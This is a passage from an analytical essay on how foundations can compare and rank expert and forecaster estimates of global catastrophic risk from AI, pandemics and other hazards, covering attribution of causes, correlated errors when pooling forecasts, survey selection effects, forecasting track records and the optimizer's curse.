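|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| B | 12% | 15% | 80% |
| C | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 25% |

In the table, the median estimate for AI is expert A's 10%, and the median for any cause is expert B's 15%. Dividing the first by the second gives a share that none of the three experts believes. The median of the experts' individual shares better summarizes how they compare AI with other causes, but calculating it requires the same panel to answer both questions. Using shares also largely cancels out differences in how worried the experts are overall. Expert A's estimates are ten times expert C's, but both attribute a quarter of the risk to AI.

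In September 2026 the institute asked four leading language models similar questions, with no assumption about progress. The median answers for 2100 were 12.3% for an AI catastrophe and 19% for one from any cause. Dividing the first by the second puts AI's share at about 65%, compared with half for the experts, whose medians were 5% and 10%. Models can answer hundreds of such questions without fatigue affecting the results, but the four models' answers about AI varied widely, from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

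### When two hazards cause one catastrophe

Some experts in Wave 9 doubted that anyone can divide the risk between AI and other causes. Those who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI routes substantial risks in their own right.

This disagreement is partly about what will happen and partly about which catastrophes to label as AI catastrophes. Suppose two experts agree that there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe in which AI acts on its own, a 6% chance of one in which terrorists release a pathogen they designed with AI, and a 5% chance of one in which AI plays no part, for a total of 15%. If the first expert counts the pathogen as an AI catastrophe and the second doesn't, the first will put AI's share of the total at 67% and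 the second at 27%. Two experts who agree on every probability could therefore differ as much as the panel's rapid and slow figures do.

Wave 9 covered catastrophes "directly caused by AI". That wording helps in clear cases, but if terrorists use AI to attack with a pathogen, a reader could fairly call the pathogen, the terrorists or the AI the direct cause. In one set of Metaculus questions about which cause would be to blame if a global catastrophe happened, the answers once added up to 150%.

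The same problem may have affected the tournament. Experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and for the use of biological weapons by states and non-state groups, but very different ones for the overall risk from pathogens. Williams suggests that some experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. The question about non-state groups covered only people and organisations, so those experts could include that risk only in their overall forecast.

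One way around the problem is to compare the total risk under different assumptions about AI, so that nobody has to assign a cause. The median Wave 9 expert gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and 15% if progress is rapid. The five-point difference reflects the risk from AI-designed pathogens, however they are classified, and any lives that AI saves, such as by speeding up vaccines. But it measures the effect of faster progress rather than the effect of AI, and a world with rapid progress may differ from a slower one in other ways that affect war or disease.

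### Different evidence in each row

Even if a panel defines every hazard perfectly, it has to judge them from very different evidence. For natural pathogens, the tournament's teams could start from history. Most estimated that a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years had a 0.1% to 0.5% chance of occurring in any given year, and the most common estimates were about 0.3% or slightly higher. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one such disease by 2100 would be roughly 20% to 24%. Forecasters then argued about whether modern medicine had lowered the rate and whether air travel had raised it, and their medians suggest that most thought the rate had fallen.

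Forecasters had no such starting point for most kinds of biological attack. They disagreed about whether to count attempts and suspected cases, and most counted only attacks that would have met the question's threshold, which usually left them with none. AI has never come close to causing a global catastrophe, so there were no past cases to count. Instead, the briefing for the AI extinction question listed earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. If participants anchored on those figures, this affected only the AI row of the table.

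Expertise was just as uneven. The tournament had about 30 AI experts but only 14 biology experts. Eight were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 were left for the final survey on pathogens. About 160 participants estimated the risk of extinction by nuclear war, but only 14 of them were nuclear experts. When one panel judges every hazard, most of its members are outsiders on any given one, but specialists who each judge only their own field can't put the hazards on one scale.

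## Whether pooling and ranking reduce error or carry it forward

Nobody on a panel knows much about every hazard, and a foundation can only partly make up for this by asking more people. Averaging their answers tends to cancel mistakes that differ from person to person, because some people guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares, however many people answer.

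### How much a hundred experts are worth

Suppose each expert's estimate of a risk is typically wrong by a factor of ten, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Measured in orders of magnitude, the error then has a standard deviation, σ, of 1. The correlation between two experts' errors, ρ, is 0 if one expert's mistake reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same mistake. If a team averages n experts on this scale, the variance of the result (the square of its typical error) is

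variance of the average = σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n

The first term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The second grows towards ρσ² and stays there.

| Number of experts | Typical error if ρ = 0 | Typical error if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

If experts' errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates is typically within about 25% of the truth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically wrong by a factor of six, and adding another 2,900 experts hardly helps. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the error due to correlation as constant, whatever the group's size. Any known tendency to err in one direction adds to this error. If every expert overestimates the risk by half an order of magnitude, so does the average.

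Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, treat a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for that number, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation is 0.6, a hundred experts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent experts, and adding more experts would never raise that number to two.

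The 0.6 is only an illustration for AI, but it isn't extreme. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between forecasts, which can be higher than the correlations between errors because accurate forecasters agree with one another even when their errors are unrelated. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors in extinction forecasts without knowing the true risks.

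The spread of a panel's answers doesn't reveal a shared error either. In the example with 100 experts, a survey team that calculated a margin of error in the usual way, from how much the answers differ, would conclude that the average was accurate to within about 16%. That margin would fairly describe how well the 100 experts represent others like them, but the average would still typically be wrong by a factor of six.

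Adding people from a different background can help more than adding people from the same one. Suppose the 100 experts come from two equal camps, with a correlation of 0.6 inside each camp and none between them. The typical error falls from a factor of six to about three and a half. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) argues that the best person to add to a group is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', and that this person is sometimes less skilled.

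They also defend averaging when experts err in the same direction. Suppose one expert overestimates a risk by an order of magnitude and another by half an order. Their average is too high by three-quarters of an order, which is worse than the better expert's estimate. But if a foundation can't tell which expert is better, the average gives it a slightly lower expected squared error than picking one of them at random. When Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a study that had deliberately pushed people towards biased sports predictions, the group's average wasn't very accurate, but it was still more accurate than its members' predictions.

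So pooling is usually better than trusting one panel member, but it can still leave the foundation far from the truth, and discussion doesn't always help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that people who see one another's estimates move closer together without becoming more accurate. It also cites studies showing that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger for more capable models. A team that replaces its experts with several leading models may therefore get less independent advice than it expects.

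### How the panel changes the answer

Groups that differ in background also give very different estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their answers to a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment ranged from 5% to 95%, and their median was five times that of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. The audience at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 arrived with higher estimates than either group.

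| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI safety and existential risk leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Same outcome as the AI researchers, if AI development goes largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
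| Harvard audience, after the event | As above | 60–80% | 56.9% |

Some of the differences come from how the questions were asked. The question put to the safety leaders didn't mention AI, which should make their figure higher than one for AI alone, but it stopped at 2100, which should make the figure lower. It also left out the word "severe", and one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. The Harvard audience chose among seven ranges instead of writing a number, and they answered more than two years after the AI researchers, when AI had become far more capable.

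The event itself explains less of the Harvard figure of 70% than the 20-percentage-point rise in the median suggests. The median rose that much because it moved from one answer range to the next, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The mean rose by only about six points, and the audience and the AI researchers were already 34 points apart before anyone had spoken. Most of that gap must come from who attended, the condition in the question, the answer format and the date.

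Still, the hour or so of talk and discussion affected people differently. Among the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine moved to a higher range and none to a lower one. Among the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. The audience as a whole also became more confident. But when newcomers learn about a subject from the same event, their errors probably become more alike, so greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

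Kestin and Soares asked their audience about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two earlier surveys had used the same sentence, so the results can be compared without differences in wording. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. News about AI may have raised agreement between the surveys, but it can hardly explain why agreement was so much higher among voters in 2023 than among students a year later.

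### Who becomes an expert

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection inflates almost every published estimate. Many people go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might end badly. Among AI safety researchers, a high P(doom) has also become a way to show commitment to the cause. Many forecasters belong to the effective altruism movement or are close to it, and people who worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

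Selection can also make estimates too low. Kestin and Soares point out that people may choose a career in AI partly because they don't think it's dangerous, and that researchers may be too optimistic about how easily they can solve the problems. Narayanan and Kapoor know of such reasons but find them less persuasive. They mostly set them aside because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but placing the burden there doesn't show that the typical estimate is too high.

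They find that the logarithmic score, a common way of marking forecasts, also pushes estimates upward. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to choose a figure near the top of their range. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, they can expect the best score by reporting the mean, 0.37%, rather than the middle value, 0.1%. But 0.37% is also the fair price for a bet on the event, so it seems wrong to call it inflated.

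### Did unworried researchers stay away?

Even if AI researchers were unbiased, a survey of them could be biased if the worried ones were more likely to reply. AI Impacts has several reasons for thinking this had little effect on its 2023 survey. The most direct is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. For these people, the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they feared extinction.

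People who work on AI safety probably did reply more often, but there can't have been many of them, since only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. AI Impacts also found that women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so having fewer of them lowered the result.

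Some researchers refuse because they dislike this kind of survey. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of those who didn't reply, though Grace doubts that it is so many. At 10%, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the median would still be 5% and the mean would fall from 16.2% to about 14.8%.

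This is fairly good evidence that the median reflects the views of AI researchers. Even a perfect response rate, though, wouldn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about who becomes an AI researcher. And people who had barely considered the question may have answered 5% just because that number comes to mind when somebody wants to say "unlikely, but not negligible".

### Whether track records can settle it

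If groups disagree because of who belongs to them, a foundation could try to find out which group forecasts better. Karger's 2022 tournament included short-run questions partly for this purpose. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

The near-tie between superforecasters and experts was typical of the tournament, where only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups, a gap that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

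By this measure, the participants' pooled forecast, the median, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It also seems to have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but not more accurate than extending the trend.

On AI, though, both groups made the same mistake. These are the average probabilities that they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
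|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Any average of the two groups' forecasts for the Olympiad result, 2.3% and 8.6%, would still have implied that it was unlikely. Both groups also misjudged green technology, but there they expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Any average of those two medians is at least $3 too low.

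A shared mistake about the speed of AI progress could carry over into estimates of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. If the whole panel misjudges the speed, adding panellists won't reduce the resulting error in its overall estimate.

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI progress, but that doesn't show that their higher estimates of extinction risk are closer too, since someone can be right about AI's abilities and wrong about the danger. When the institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

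That result doesn't prove that accuracy and judgment about extinction are unrelated. It rests on only 38 questions, and because several concerned the same trend in AI, they weren't all independent tests of accuracy. More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

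Before these results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusts the tournament's extinction figures should prefer the superforecasters' figures, because past research had found that forecasting experts were more accurate than specialists. So far, results on the tournament's short-run questions don't support that preference.

### Why scores barely punish overestimates of rare events

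Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any ordinary track record could show that someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

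Their scores are almost the same. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and even for those events the honest forecaster's expected advantage is tiny. Luck on all the other events also moves both scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of ranking the better forecaster first under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

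These numbers assume that the two people forecast different events. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, so luck on the other 99% of events affects both scores equally. The number of questions then falls to roughly 100,000 under either rule, which is still far more than 38, or than any person could answer carefully.

A judge could detect exaggeration more easily by asking only about rare events. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events should expect about three to happen, with only a 5% chance that none does. If none happens, the judge has good reason to think the forecaster exaggerates. The same test takes about 3,000 events for a forecaster who says 0.1%. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate when they call such exaggeration undetectable, but they're right about existing forecasting records.

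### The top of a ranking is probably too high

Errors that remain after pooling cause another problem when somebody ranks the results. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if people estimate several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because somebody overestimated it, so the highest estimate is often too high. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The contractor who bids lowest for a job has often underestimated its cost.

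Suppose three hazards all have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate has an independent error of one order of magnitude. The highest of the three estimates will on average be 0.85 orders of magnitude too high, so the hazard ranked worst will typically appear to have a risk of about 1 in 140. The problem is smaller when the true risks are far apart. If each is ten times the next, the highest estimate is on average 0.54 orders too high, and the right hazard comes first 73% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A fault in their original simulation had produced 0.22 instead of 0.54.

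The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by a statistician who worked on the same problem independently, stresses that people can choose well and still be subject to the curse. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the hazard ranked highest is still the best guess for the worst one, but the foundation should expect that hazard's true risk to be lower than the estimate.

Choosing the top-ranked item works less well when some estimates are much less reliable than others. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* simulates a choice among 30 charitable programmes, half of them well studied and half speculative. The two kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative programme ranked first 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Donors who considered only the well-studied programmes and chose the one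 with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as donors who chose the highest estimate overall.

### Correcting the estimates for AI and pandemics

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, which is what somebody would have guessed before seeing the estimate. Less reliable estimates move further:

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 / (1 + (error spread / prior spread)²)

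The error spread is the standard deviation of the estimate's error, and the prior spread is how widely true values vary around the prior. To apply this to hazards, we can write each risk as the exponent of a power of ten, so that 1 in 1,000 is −3. We assume a prior centred on 1 in 1,000 with a spread of 1, so most hazards have risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Ord estimates the risk at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. We assume that the error spread is 1 for AI but only 0.3, or a factor of two, for pandemics. The prior and both error spreads are invented.

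For AI, α is 0.5, so the corrected estimate is halfway between −1 and −3, which is −2, or 1 in 100. For pandemics, α is about 0.92, so the estimate falls only from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 40, and pandemics now rank first.

However, 1 in 100 and 1 in 40 are medians, and a funder who wants to save the most lives should use the mean. The corrected view of AI is still very uncertain and leaves about an 8% chance that the risk is above 1 in 10. That possibility raises the mean risk from AI to about 3.6%, slightly above the mean of about 3.1% for pandemics. The correction's main effect is to reduce a threefold difference to almost nothing, so a small advantage in what a dollar achieves would be enough to justify funding work on either hazard over the other.

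The order also depends on a prior that nobody can check:

| Prior | Corrected estimate for AI | Corrected estimate for pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 1 in 1,000, spread of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40 |
| Centred on 1 in 100, spread of 1 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 33 |
| Centred on 1 in 1,000, spread of 2 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 32 |

Someone who thinks AI is unlike any other hazard can reject a common prior. The error spreads are just as easy to dispute. Fodor put the pandemic risk at 1 in 500,000, four orders of magnitude below Ord's figure, so a likely error of only a factor of two looks too small. If the error spread were 1 for both hazards, the corrected estimates would be 1 in 100 for AI and about 1 in 170 for pandemics, and AI would still rank above pandemics.

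Ord could also reply that his 1 in 10 already includes a prior. If he began with a low estimate and raised it as far as he thought the arguments justified, another correction would count the same doubts twice. titotal makes a similar point about GiveWell, which ranks charities. GiveWell multiplies the benefit that studies found for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence is weak, and titotal thinks a full correction on top of this would be a mistake.

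### Errors that cancel between hazards

Correlated errors are a problem for pooling but can help with ranking, because a panel's general pessimism largely cancels out in a comparison of its estimates for two hazards. If each estimate is typically off by one order of magnitude, the gap between them is typically off by 1.4 orders if the errors are independent, but only 0.6 if their correlation is 0.8. titotal notes that correlation between the errors also weakens the optimizer's curse. This is a reason to ask one panel about every hazard, although doing so doesn't help with a mistake that affects only AI, such as a wrong guess about the speed of progress.

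Rankings without probabilities are still subject to the curse. titotal thinks that replacing a calculation with a gut feeling makes the curse worse, because it adds another way to be wrong. A foundation that has only a ranking also can't apply the correction, which requires the sizes of the estimates and of their errors. This gives numerical probabilities an advantage, but a modest one, because for AI the sizes of the errors are themselves guesses.

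GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, and relies mainly on examining its leading charities closely. A foundation could do the same with hazards by checking the estimate at the top of its list before spending much money. But it would also need to check some hazards further down. Otherwise it would catch only overestimates and miss any hazard that ranked low because somebody had underestimated it.
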